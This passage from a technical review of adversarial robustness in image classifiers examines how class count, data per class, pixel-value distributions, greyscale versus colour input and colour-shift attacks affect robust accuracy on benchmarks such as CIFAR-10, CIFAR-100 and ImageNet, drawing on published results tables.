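- an attack on a randomly chosen wrong class needs, on average, the mean of r_k over all k ≠ y

Adding a class without changing the scores of the old classes can only shrink the old classes' regions. The distance from an image to the edge of its correct region can then only decrease, which helps an untargeted attacker, while the distance to any existing target region can only increase, which hinders a targeted one. In practice, the model is retrained and the old scores change too, so this is a tendency with exceptions.

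The size of the effect depends on how many of the extra classes lie close to a given image. If each wrong class had an independent 5% chance of being within the attack budget, 0.95⁹ or 63% of images would be safe with ten classes, and 0.95⁹⁹ or 0.6% with a hundred. Real scores fall far less, because most classes are far from any given image. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) found that adversarially trained models under attack mostly confuse similar classes, such as cats with dogs in CIFAR-10 and 6 with 8 in SVHN. In STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, the models almost never mistook dogs for trucks. Adding trucks to a set of animals should therefore lower robustness only slightly, and less than adding wolves to a set that already has dogs.

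*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) has figures for both kinds of attack. It introduced a black-box attack that sees only the winning class, and tested it on undefended networks. These are the median L2 distances after 20,000 queries per image:

| Dataset | Network | Untargeted | Random target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20-layer ResNet | 0.13 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20-layer ResNet | 0.06 | 0.29 | 4.8 |
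| ImageNet | 50-layer ResNet | 0.84 | 10.95 | 13.0 |

The untargeted distance halves and the targeted distance grows from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, as expected from the argument about regions. A second network design, DenseNet, gave the same pattern. The ImageNet ratio is less informative, because the targeted attack was still improving after 25,000 queries. For comparison, *HopSkipJumpAttack* cites an L2 distance of only 0.96 for a targeted white-box attack on ImageNet. Most of the 13-fold ratio seems to come from the limit on queries.

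An L2 distance grows with the number of values in an image, so the larger untargeted distance on ImageNet, 0.84, does not by itself show that ImageNet models are harder to fool than CIFAR ones. Spread evenly, the change is 0.55 grey levels per value on ImageNet, compared with 0.60 on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) also reports that ImageNet models appear harder to fool than CIFAR ones under two black-box attacks, and suggests that class count and input size may both play a part. For a third black-box attack, SimBA, it found that datasets with fewer classes required more noise.

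### Targeted and untargeted scoring

Many papers that attack ImageNet models report how often the attack produces a chosen wrong class. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explain why in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. An untargeted attack may only make the model mistake a German shepherd for a Doberman, which is hardly a meaningful failure. They therefore drew 1,000 ImageNet images, gave each a random target class, and reported the attack's success rate along with the model's accuracy. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they ran untargeted attacks on the whole test set.

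This rule is sensible for showing that an attack is strong, because hitting a random target is harder. But Athalye and colleagues point out that robustness to untargeted attacks is the harder claim for a defender, so a defence paper that reports only attacks with random targets uses the easier test.

Subtracting a targeted success rate from 100% also doesn't give robust accuracy, because an attack can cause errors without reaching its target. Suppose a model classifies every clean image correctly and an attack reaches its target class on 40% of them. If the attack pushes another 30% into other wrong classes, robust accuracy is 30%, and an untargeted attack might lower it further. RobustBench counts any wrong class as an error, so a targeted ImageNet result isn't directly comparable with its scores.

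### Growing sets of classes

The most direct experiment is to vary the number of classes within one dataset. Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, did this for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the classes labelled 0 to n, raised n, and trained again. They attacked each network with FGSM, PGD, a randomised FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 change. They counted only images that the network had classified correctly, so that a fall in clean accuracy would not be mistaken for a fall in robustness.

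Robustness fell on all three datasets as classes were added, though the curves are noisy and Sun and colleagues acknowledge "stochastic effects". None of the networks had a defence. The classes were also added in a fixed order. In CIFAR-10 the sixth class is dogs, which are easy to confuse with cats, the fourth class, so the effect of having six classes can't be separated from the effect of adding dogs.

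Each new class also added training images, so some of the fall in robustness that Sun and colleagues attributed to class count could be due to the extra data. When they kept the classes fixed in another experiment in the same paper, the robustness of undefended networks first fell as the training set grew, and rose only once the set was very large.

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) addressed part of this problem using MNIST. They trained nine networks on two to ten digits with all available images, so the total grew while the number per digit stayed near 6,000. They then trained nine more with the total fixed at 10,000 images, so the number per digit fell from 5,000 to 1,000. Robustness fell in both series as the number of digits rose. Neither the total nor the number per digit can explain both results by itself, which makes class count a more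 likely cause. MNIST was a good choice because clean accuracy stays high for any number of digits. But the digits were again added in order, and the only attack was FGSM.

### The same images with fewer labels

Merging labels also reduces the number of classes, while keeping every image. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) did this in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*, probably the best-controlled test of class count. They picked one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs, and trained networks with between two and ten labels. The two-label network learned "dog" and "other", the three-label network learned "dog", one more class and "other", and so on up to the full ten. They trained every network adversarially on the same images, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

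Every network was tested on the same task, telling dogs from everything else. An attack counted only if it made the network label a dog as something else or something else as a dog. Making it label a cat as a truck didn't count, so networks with more labels were not penalised for having more boundaries between classes. Qian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 random orderings of the classes.

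Robust accuracy still fell as labels were added. Cutting the labels from ten to six helped little, but cutting them to four or two helped a lot. In training without attacks, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on the same two-way task. So finer labels seem to make a robust boundary harder to learn, as well as giving the attacker more boundaries to cross. The experiment stops at ten labels, so it is weak evidence about what happens with a hundred or a thousand.

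The benefit mostly disappears if the model still has to distinguish all ten classes. Qian and colleagues combined ten two-label networks into a ten-class classifier. For a ResNet-18 under 20-step PGD at L∞ 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 44.4%. A smaller network gained 8 points under L2. They designed the attacks for their own defence, so a one-point gain is weak evidence.

CIFAR-100 allows a similar test with more classes, because each image also has one of 20 coarse labels, such as fish or trees, and each coarse label covers five of the 100 classes. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 models on the 100 labels and scored their answers both ways. The attacks below are 20-step PGD at L∞ 8/255:

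| Training | Clean, 100 labels | Clean, 20 labels | Untargeted attack, 100 labels | Untargeted attack, 20 labels | Attack aimed at other coarse groups, 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 73.21% | 82.57% | 0.01% | 24.89% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 58.62% | 69.81% | 21.36% | 37.80% | 24.60% |
| TRADES | 57.12% | 67.67% | 26.69% | 41.47% | 30.00% |

The untargeted attack needs only to produce any wrong answer among the 100 labels, and the nearest wrong answer is often in the same coarse group as the correct one. Merging the labels into 20 groups therefore seems to add about 15 points of robust accuracy under this attack. For the adversarially trained model, about 21% of the wrong answers under attack fell in the correct group, compared with the 4% expected if wrong answers were spread evenly over the other 99 classes.

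Ma and colleagues therefore wrote an attack that tries each of the 95 classes outside the correct group in turn. The scores for 20 labels under this attack are only about 3 points above those for 100. The benefit of merging is probably somewhat larger, because the 100-label scores come from a single untargeted attack, which is weaker than 95 targeted attempts. Because each image needed so many attempts, the 20-label test was limited to 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.4 points. Anyone who merges labels after training needs an attack that aims at the merged labels.

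The paper prints the same untargeted figures for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, which must be a mistake. The figures are probably for 8/255, because they nearly match the paper's separate results for 50 or more steps at that budget.

### Ten classes and two tasks

Comparing datasets with the same number of classes shows how much other factors can change the score. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, compared MNIST with CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. They enlarged the MNIST digits to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three channels so the same networks could process both datasets. They drew 20 sets of starting weights for each of three network designs and used each set for both datasets.

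To separate the task from the type of image, they also blended the datasets. Each blended image is 0.5M + 0.5C, where M is an MNIST image and C is a CIFAR-10 image. Some networks learned to name the digit in the blend and others to name the object.

Their measure of robustness is a normalised area under the curve of accuracy against budget:

R = 1 / ( f(ε₀) · (ε₁ − ε₀) ) × ∫ f(ε) dε, from ε₀ to ε₁

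Here f(ε) is accuracy under attack at budget ε. With ε₀ = 0, f(ε₀) is clean accuracy, so a model that starts at 80% is not marked down against one that starts at 99%. R is 1 if the attack has no effect and close to 0 if accuracy collapses at once. Kunhardt and colleagues measured accuracy at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3. At the end of training, the average values of R were:

| Images and task | ResNet-50 | Fully connected network |
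|---|---|---|
| MNIST, name the digit | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| Blended, name the digit | 0.296 | 0.150 |
| Blended, name the object | 0.084 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, name the object | 0.139 | 0.034 |

On images that blend a digit with a photograph, the digit task is far more robust than the object task, although both have the same number of classes and use the same kind of image. The type of image also seems to matter, since digits are easier to attack with a photograph behind them. Part of that drop in robustness may be due to lower contrast, because blending halves the digit's contrast and makes a change of 0.3 twice as large relative to it.

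All these networks were undefended, and the only attack was FGSM. Kunhardt and colleagues argue that FGSM was strong enough to fool them and leave PGD to later work. The range of budgets is also a problem. A budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so most of the area under the CIFAR-10 curve comes from unrealistically large attacks. A ResNet-50 whose accuracy fell immediately from 80% on clean images to 10%, the level of guessing, would have an R of about 0.125, only slightly below the measured 0.139.

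Kunhardt and colleagues also warn against using R to compare datasets with different numbers of classes. A two-class model reduced to guessing still has 50% accuracy, while a ten-class model has 10%. If both started at 100%, R would be about 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, although both are now only guessing. For such comparisons, they suggest d′, a measure from signal detection theory that takes guessing into account.

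Li and colleagues found a similar spread among three datasets with 11 classes and 1,000 training images per class. In the hardest, the classes were photo-editing styles applied to the same photographs, so two pictures of different classes could be nearly identical. Another used 11 ordinary ImageNet categories. In the easiest, each class was random noise within its own band of brightness. FGSM damaged the style classifier most and the brightness classifier least, and robustness fell when the brightness bands overlapped. Even when the number of classes is fixed, the distance between them relative to the spread within them can evidently matter a great deal.

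### Comparing leaderboard averages

Bunzel's averages for RobustBench models, the newest of which date from 2024, are the broadest comparison across datasets. The accuracy cost is the number of points by which the robust models' clean accuracy falls short of undefended models:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images per class | L∞ budget | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Cost against same or related design | Cost against best undefended model |
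|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281 on average | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |

For CIFAR-100, the 17.47-point loss in accuracy is based largely on comparisons with undefended models of related designs. Among the ten models for which Bunzel found an undefended model of the same design, the loss is 13.96 points. The paper's tables are the better source for checking these numbers, since a figure caption gives 64% as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the text reports a model with 75.28%.

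The CIFAR-100 models are 21.3 points behind the CIFAR-10 models in robust accuracy, but most of that gap exists before any attack, because they are 20.9 points behind in clean accuracy. The attack breaks about 34 of every 100 test images on both datasets. That is 39% of the images that the CIFAR-10 models had classified correctly, and 52% for the CIFAR-100 models. The CIFAR-100 models are therefore more fragile by this share, which is the fairer measure because an attack cannot break an image that the model already gets wrong.

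Adversarial training may be harder on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 because there are fewer images per class, rather than because there are more classes. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so CIFAR-100, with ten times as many classes, has a tenth as many images in each. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests that this shortage is the cause, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) likewise calls the dataset sparser and more challenging. Neither separates the effect of the shortage from that of the number of classes. Doing so would require two series of adversarially trained models like those of Li and colleagues on MNIST, one with a fixed total number of training images and one with a fixed number per class. The classes would also have to be drawn at random, since CIFAR-100 has finer categories than CIFAR-10.

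ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100 and a mean robust accuracy almost 15 points higher. But the ImageNet attacker has half the budget, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that adding classes is harmless. For the CIFAR-100 models of Ma and colleagues, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised the score under the attack aimed at other coarse groups from 24.6% to 43.3% for adversarial training and from 30.0% to 47.2% for TRADES. These gains of 17 to 19 points are larger than ImageNet's lead over CIFAR-100. ImageNet also has more images per class and much larger pictures, so the leaderboard averages can't isolate the effect of its thousand classes.

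### Correcting for chance

A ten-class model that guesses is right 10% of the time, and a thousand-class model 0.1%. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answer for some share p of the images and guesses the rest among K classes. Its accuracy is then a = p + (1 − p)/K, which gives

p = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Applied to the mean robust accuracies:

- CIFAR-10: (53.44 − 10) / 0.9 = 48.3%
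- CIFAR-100: (32.12 − 1) / 0.99 = 31.4%
- ImageNet: (46.69 − 0.1) / 0.999 = 46.6%

The gap between the CIFAR sets shrinks from 21.3 points to 16.8, and CIFAR-10's lead over ImageNet from 6.8 points to 1.6.

These corrected figures are misleading because an attack can remove the correct answers a model would get by chance. When a model can't recognise an image, its top scores are nearly tied, and a tiny change will push the correct class out of first place. Accuracy can therefore fall to zero whatever the number of classes. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 defences to 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%, all below the 10% expected from guessing. The undefended CIFAR-100 model in the study by Ma and colleagues scored 0.01%, a hundredth of the chance level. For a ten-class model with a robust accuracy of zero, the formula gives −11%, which is meaningless as a share of images.

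Chance is still useful as a comparison. A program that always answers "cat" scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation budget, because no attack can change its answer. A robust accuracy of 10% is therefore no better than a constant answer on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is 100 times what a constant answer would score. For SVHN and GTSRB, whose classes are uneven in size, the best constant answer scores the share of the most common class, which is higher than 1/K. It is better to report this baseline next to the raw robust accuracy than to subtract it.

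## What greyscale and colour change

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST are greyscale and the other six datasets are in colour. It is tempting to explain differences in robustness that way, but "greyscale or colour" runs together three separate properties:

- the number of channels, which sets how many values an attacker can change in each pixel
- the distribution of pixel values, which in some datasets cluster near black and white
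- the usefulness of colour for identifying the class

The number of channels, the spread of pixel values and how much colour reveals about the class can each change without the others. Fashion-MNIST has one channel, like MNIST, but many more mid-grey values. SVHN and GTSRB both have three channels, but the colour of a traffic sign in GTSRB rules out most of the classes, while the colour of a house number in SVHN does not reveal the digit. Rounding every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph to 0 or 255 leaves it in colour but with only extreme values.

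### Copying a grey image into three channels

Many networks accept only three-channel input, so researchers often copy a grey image into all three channels, as Kunhardt and colleagues did with MNIST. The picture looks the same, but the input dimension of a 28 × 28 image rises from 784 to 2,352. By default, attack code changes each copy separately.

Consider one neuron in a linear first layer, and one pixel with grey value g. The neuron multiplies the three copies by weights w_R, w_G and w_B and adds the results, so the pixel contributes (w_R + w_G + w_B) × g. With an L∞ budget of ε, the largest change in that contribution is:

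- ε × |w_R + w_G + w_B| if the attacker changes the grey image before copying
- ε × (|w_R| + |w_G| + |w_B|) if the attacker changes each copy separately

A linear model might give a pixel's red, green and blue channels weights of 0.5, −0.3 and −0.1. If all three channels must change by the same amount, as in a greyscale image, a change of up to ε can shift the model's output by at most 0.1ε. If each channel can change separately by up to ε, the largest shift is 0.9ε, nine times as large. The two limits are equal if all three weights have the same sign. For independent random weights with a mean of zero, the limit for separate changes is larger by a factor of about √3 on average, which agrees with the √d rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

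Training on copied images does little to remove this weakness. The three weights always receive the same input and therefore the same gradient, so training changes them by the same amount. The random differences between their starting values remain unless the training method also shrinks all weights towards zero. A network first trained on colour photographs may be more vulnerable, because some of its neurons will have learned to respond to differences between channels.

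Under L2, copying can help either the attacker or the defender. With the weights above, the largest effect rises from 0.1ε to 0.59ε. With three equal weights of 1/3, it falls from ε to 0.58ε, because the same change made in all three channels counts three times in the squared L2 norm. The simplest remedy under either norm is to make the copying step part of the model, so that the attack acts on the single grey channel.

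### What conversion to grey removes

The usual formula for turning a colour pixel into a grey one is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Any change that leaves Y the same, such as raising red by 8 levels and lowering green by 4.07, has no effect on a model that first converts its input to greyscale. Conversion removes two of the three directions in which each pixel can change.

An L∞ attack on a colour image can produce every grey change that an attack on the grey image could produce at the same ε. The three greyscale coefficients are positive and sum to 1, so raising all three channels by ε raises the grey value Y by the full ε. Under L2, a perturbation of size ε to a single pixel changes Y by at most 0.67ε, so conversion weakens the attacker somewhat compared with the same L2 budget applied to the grey image.

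### Rounding pixels to a few values

If the true pixel values are nearly all black or white, a defender can try to erase an attack by rounding. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on five datasets. For k permitted levels and a value x between 0 and 1, the rounded value is

T(x) = ⌊(k − 1)x + 0.5⌋ / (k − 1)

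where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. With k = 2, everything below 0.5 becomes 0 and the rest becomes 1.

Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD gets no useful signal and the model looks robust. Chen and colleagues instead used the method of Athalye and colleagues, which computes the model's output with the real rounding step but the gradient with a smooth substitute. The table shows their results for existing models with two-level rounding applied to the input.

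| Dataset | Training | L∞ budget | Clean, no rounding | Robust, no rounding | Clean, two levels | Robust, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.3 | 99.17% | 0.00% | 98.76% | 75.39% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 0.3 | 98.40% | 92.72% | 98.18% | 97.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 0.1 | 91.18% | 0.00% | 77.18% | 38.07% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial | 0.1 | 86.26% | 71.53% | 82.68% | 66.52% |
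| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 2/255 | 95.01% | 4.20% | 38.30% | 18.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 8/255 | 87.25% | 45.50% | 74.59% | 34.30% |
| GTSRB | Ordinary | 8/255 | 97.35% | 7.83% | 61.91% | 32.12% |
| GTSRB | Adversarial | 8/255 | 94.11% | 74.34% | 68.43% | 55.55% |
| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 1/255 | 94.50% | 27.50% | 50.80% | 24.40% |
| ImageNet subset | Adversarial | 4/255 | 96.40% | 5.20% | 56.20% | 11.90% |

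MNIST is the only dataset where adversarial training adds a lot of robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The attack budgets differ between rows, so this table can't be used to compare ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The attack on the ordinary ImageNet model also had just one step. Chen and colleagues removed the darkest images from GTSRB, which probably made the task easier.

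The MNIST figure of 97.32% may be somewhat too high. When Chen and colleagues trained the model further on rounded images, robust accuracy was 92.89%. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports 91% for a similar model, with 20 random restarts of the attack on each image.

Eykholt and colleagues also counted pixel values in MNIST. About 82% are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. At a budget of 0.3, an attacker can push a value across the 0.5 threshold only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. About three-quarters of the remaining 10% do, or some 59 of the 784 pixels. Raising the budget to 0.35 adds only about ten more. This fits their results, in which the same increase lowered the accuracy of an ordinary model with rounding from 74.64% to 64.11%, while the adversarially trained model of Mądry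 and colleagues, which had no rounding, fell from 89.72% to 34.88%.

On photographs, rounding pixel values can make an attack stronger. Changing a value from 127 to 128 is invisible, but two-level rounding turns it into a jump from 0 to 255. More levels make the jumps smaller and preserve more of the picture, but also let the attacker cross a rounding boundary from more starting values. On CIFAR-10 with 32 levels, the ordinary model kept a clean accuracy of 94.40%, but its robust accuracy was only 4.51%.

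Chen and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by choosing the permitted values from the data. One method took the most common colour, discarded all colours close to it, and repeated. Another, k-medoids, picked colours that minimised the total distance to all pixels. For two grey values on Fashion-MNIST, k-medoids with retraining raised the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 74.32%, about three points above the model without rounding. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, adversarially trained models gained at most about two points. On ImageNet, accuracy with 500 colours rose from a very low 5.2% to 16.0%.

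Their explanation is that the values in a good set must be far enough apart that an attack cannot move a pixel from one to another, and close enough to the original pixels to preserve the picture. MNIST's two clusters of pixel values meet both conditions, but the colours in photographs do not form such clusters.

### Changing only the distribution of pixel values

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, altered the datasets themselves, then trained and tested on the altered versions. For MNIST, they averaged each pixel with its neighbours and kept the larger of the average and the original value, which gave the strokes soft grey edges. For CIFAR-10, they pushed each channel value towards 0 or 1:

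x̂ = sign(2x − 1) × |2x − 1|^(2/p) / 2 + 1/2

"On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions" uses "saturation" to mean pushing pixel values towards 0 or 1, rather than the usual sense of colourfulness. The parameter p sets the strength of the effect. At p = 2 the image stays the same, and at p = ∞ every value is 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours for an RGB pixel. The L∞ budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

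| Version | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, PGD training | Robust, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to 0 or 1 | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 5 × 5 pixels | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, smoothed over 8 × 8 pixels | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, original (p = 2) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
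| CIFAR-10, p = 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, p = 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, p = ∞ | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Increasing p from 2 to 16 raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 36 points, while an ordinary model's clean accuracy falls by about two. The number of channels, the classes and the objects shown stay the same. So a large part of the usual gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 could come from pixel values rather than colour or task difficulty.

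These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues. Both groups adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with two levels per channel and tested them at 8/255, but Ding and colleagues report 79.7% and Chen and colleagues 38.32%. The main reason must be when the rounding happens. Ding and colleagues' attacker starts from an already rounded image and can move each value by at most 8 from 0 or 255, whereas Chen and colleagues' attacker changes the photograph before rounding and can flip any value near the threshold. An attacker who tampers with a real scene or an ordinary image file also acts before the rounding, so the 79.7% is no reason to add rounding to a deployed classifier.

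Spreading pixel values apart also makes a fixed budget smaller relative to the picture. At p = 4, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.72, more than twice as far from mid-grey, while the attacker's budget stays at 8/255. Lower contrast has the opposite effect, as in Kunhardt and colleagues' blended images. Pan and Zufelt retrained undefended networks on images at half, normal and double contrast. On MNIST, clean accuracy stayed between 97.97% and 98.44%, but the half-contrast network was 7 to 8 points less robust than the others at 2/255. The gap reached 33 points under FGSM at 16/255. Higher contrast also mostly improved robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though doubling it sometimes hurt at 16/255.

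Ding and colleagues tested two explanations for their results and found that neither was complete. The first was that a value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which limits the attack. When they let the attack leave the permitted range, robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 43.2% to 43.0% on the original CIFAR-10 and from 79.7% to 79.4% at p = ∞. The second was the distance between classes. They shrank the contrast of the original and two-level MNIST until the average L2 distance between classes matched that of a smoothed version. The smoothed version scored 91.3%, the original 94.6% and the two-level one 98.6%, so distance between classes evidently matters less here than how the values are arranged.

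Ordinary changes in exposure can affect robust accuracy. Ding and colleagues brightened and darkened CIFAR-10 images by raising each pixel value to a power between 0.6 and 1.4. Clean accuracy under ordinary training stayed almost constant, but robust accuracy under PGD training varied widely. They also reduced Fashion-MNIST pictures to their outlines, which made them harder to classify but easier to defend. Clean accuracy under ordinary training fell from 92.7% to 88.3%, since outlines contain less information, but robust accuracy rose from 65.3% to 86.6%.

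### Colour as a clue to the class

A small L∞ budget can barely change an object's overall colour. At 8/255, a sign's average red value moves by at most 8 levels, and the difference between its average red and average blue by at most 16, so a sign that averages 150 red and 50 blue stays red.

Eykholt and colleagues tested a colour check on a mixture of GTSRB and LISA, a set of American traffic signs. They attacked an ordinary classifier so that it mistook stop signs for particular blue or yellow signs, then used a separate program to find each sign's main colour. The program still identified red in 93.5% of the 13,633 images that fooled the classifier with blue targets and 95.3% of the 2,389 with yellow ones. But the attack was not designed to fool the colour program. When they explored the limits of the perturbation budget around each stop sign, the program's output was stable for only about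 75% of the signs, and the failures were mostly dark or otherwise poor pictures. A colour check also can't help when the attacker's target is another red sign.

Adversarially trained networks also seem to learn to use colour. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) tested models on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images reduced to their average colour. Models trained against L2 attacks did better than both ordinary models and chance. On ImageNet, adding a coloured frame five pixels wide, which covers less than 9% of the picture, reduced accuracy more than twice as much for robust models as for ordinary ones.

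A model that relies on colour can lose a lot of accuracy when colour is removed. In *The Shape of Events* (2026), an adversarially trained ImageNet model scored 66.02% on the normal validation images, 49.50% on grey versions of them, and 21.27% on ImageNet-Sketch, a separate set of black-and-white drawings. The model had trained on colour images, so the drop on grey versions measures how much the model depends on colour, not how much colour the task requires.

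SVHN is the opposite case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) tested a method on it that trains a classifier to withstand a particular kind of change in its images. The method improved accuracy by close to 3 points over ordinary training when images changed from grey to colour, but made no real difference when they changed from colour to grey. Some SVHN images are already close to grey.

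### Attacks that change colour

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, attacked colour directly. They converted each image to HSV, a system that describes a pixel by hue (its place on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of red, green and blue). They then shifted all pixels by the same amounts:

- H′ = (H + δ_H) mod 1
- S′ = S + δ_S, clipped to the range from 0 to 1
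- V′ = V

The attack makes up to 1,000 random guesses at δ_H and δ_S. It begins with hue alone and gradually allows larger changes in saturation, so that most images keep a natural colourfulness. On CIFAR-10, these were the results:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG16 network | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
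| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The attack's first guess fooled the ordinary network on more than 14% of images. L∞ training gave almost no protection, which would make sense if it encourages a network to rely on colour. The attack uses no gradients, so hidden gradients can't explain the 69.1% in the last row, although a better search might lower it.

L∞ tests miss hue-shift attacks because these change individual channel values by far more than the usual budget of 8 levels. Shifting the hue of a reddish pixel (200, 50, 50) by a third of the wheel gives (50, 200, 50), a change of 150 levels in two channels. The shift also raises luminance (Y) from 95 to 138, so converting the input to grey would still leave a change of 43 levels.

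An attack that changes hue and saturation but holds value (V) fixed cannot alter MNIST or Fashion-MNIST images, because their single-channel pixels have only a value. One could copy a digit into three channels and tint it, but this would test how the network handles the extra channels, which are not part of the dataset.

*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) limits the colour change. Its attack, ReColorAdv, applies a single function f to every pixel, so pixels of the same colour always receive the same new colour. The attack stores f as a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. PGD adjusts the grid to cause an error, with a penalty for moving similar colours in different directions. In the RGB version, each channel may change by up to 0.1 of its range, or about 25 levels. A second version uses CIELUV, a colour space in which distances roughly match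 the differences people see.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean | ReColorAdv, RGB | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | L∞ at 8/255 | CIELUV and L∞ together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.2% | 5.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against L∞ | 84.8% | 74.9% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 8.9% |
| TRADES | 84.4% | 81.3% | 59.2% | 53.6% | 22.0% |

Here L∞ training helps a lot, unlike in Hosseini and Poovendran's test, presumably because the colours can't change as much. But the combined attack lowers the TRADES model's accuracy from 53.6% to 22.0%, so an L∞ score alone can be a poor guide to robustness to both kinds of change. A one-channel version of f could only brighten or darken an image, so running the attack on MNIST would only test robustness to changes in brightness.

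Later attacks are designed to use believable colours. *ColorFool* (2019) recolours separate regions of an image within chosen ranges, with special care for people, sky, plants and water. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) takes its colours from a library of real scenes and refines them with gradients from a substitute model. cAdv steers a network built to colour black-and-white photographs.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, tested whether people notice colour attacks. They ran three such attacks on a ResNet-50 that was adversarially trained for ImageNet at 4/255, using 2,966 validation images that the model classified correctly. Volunteers who had passed a colour-blindness test then rated pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

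| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating, attacked images | Mean rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shift | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

None of the attacks produced images that came close to passing as unmodified, and the most successful attack was also the most obvious. That matters if the attacker has to escape notice, but a person can spot a strange colour and still name the object, so the model's answer is still an error. The simple colour shift succeeded on only 14.2% of these images, compared with over 90% of the CIFAR-10 test set, so results from one colour dataset don't transfer easily to another.

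### The same images in colour and in grey

The evidence from direct comparisons is thin. Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks that convert every image to grey before classifying it, and let the attacker change the colour original:

| Model | Clean | ReColorAdv, CIELUV | L∞ at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, colour | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Undefended, grey | 88.3% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Trained against ReColorAdv, colour | 88.7% | 45.8% | 5.7% |
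| Trained against ReColorAdv, grey | 85.8% | 38.9% | 4.2% |

Removing colour lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points and did not usefully improve robustness, even against ReColorAdv, an attack that changes an image's colours. Among models trained against ReColorAdv, the colour model still correctly classified 52% of the images it had got right before the attack, and the grey model 45%. Laidlaw and Feizi did not train a grey model against L∞ attacks, which would have been the most useful comparison for RobustBench readers.

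*Foundation Model-oriented Robustness* (2023) also found that using one channel did not protect a ResNet, this time against images altered by a generative system. The system seemed to change shapes more because colour was missing. With faces, *What's color got to do with it?* (2023) found that deeper networks trained on grey images were about as accurate as those trained in colour, while shallow ones were less accurate. It measured only clean accuracy.

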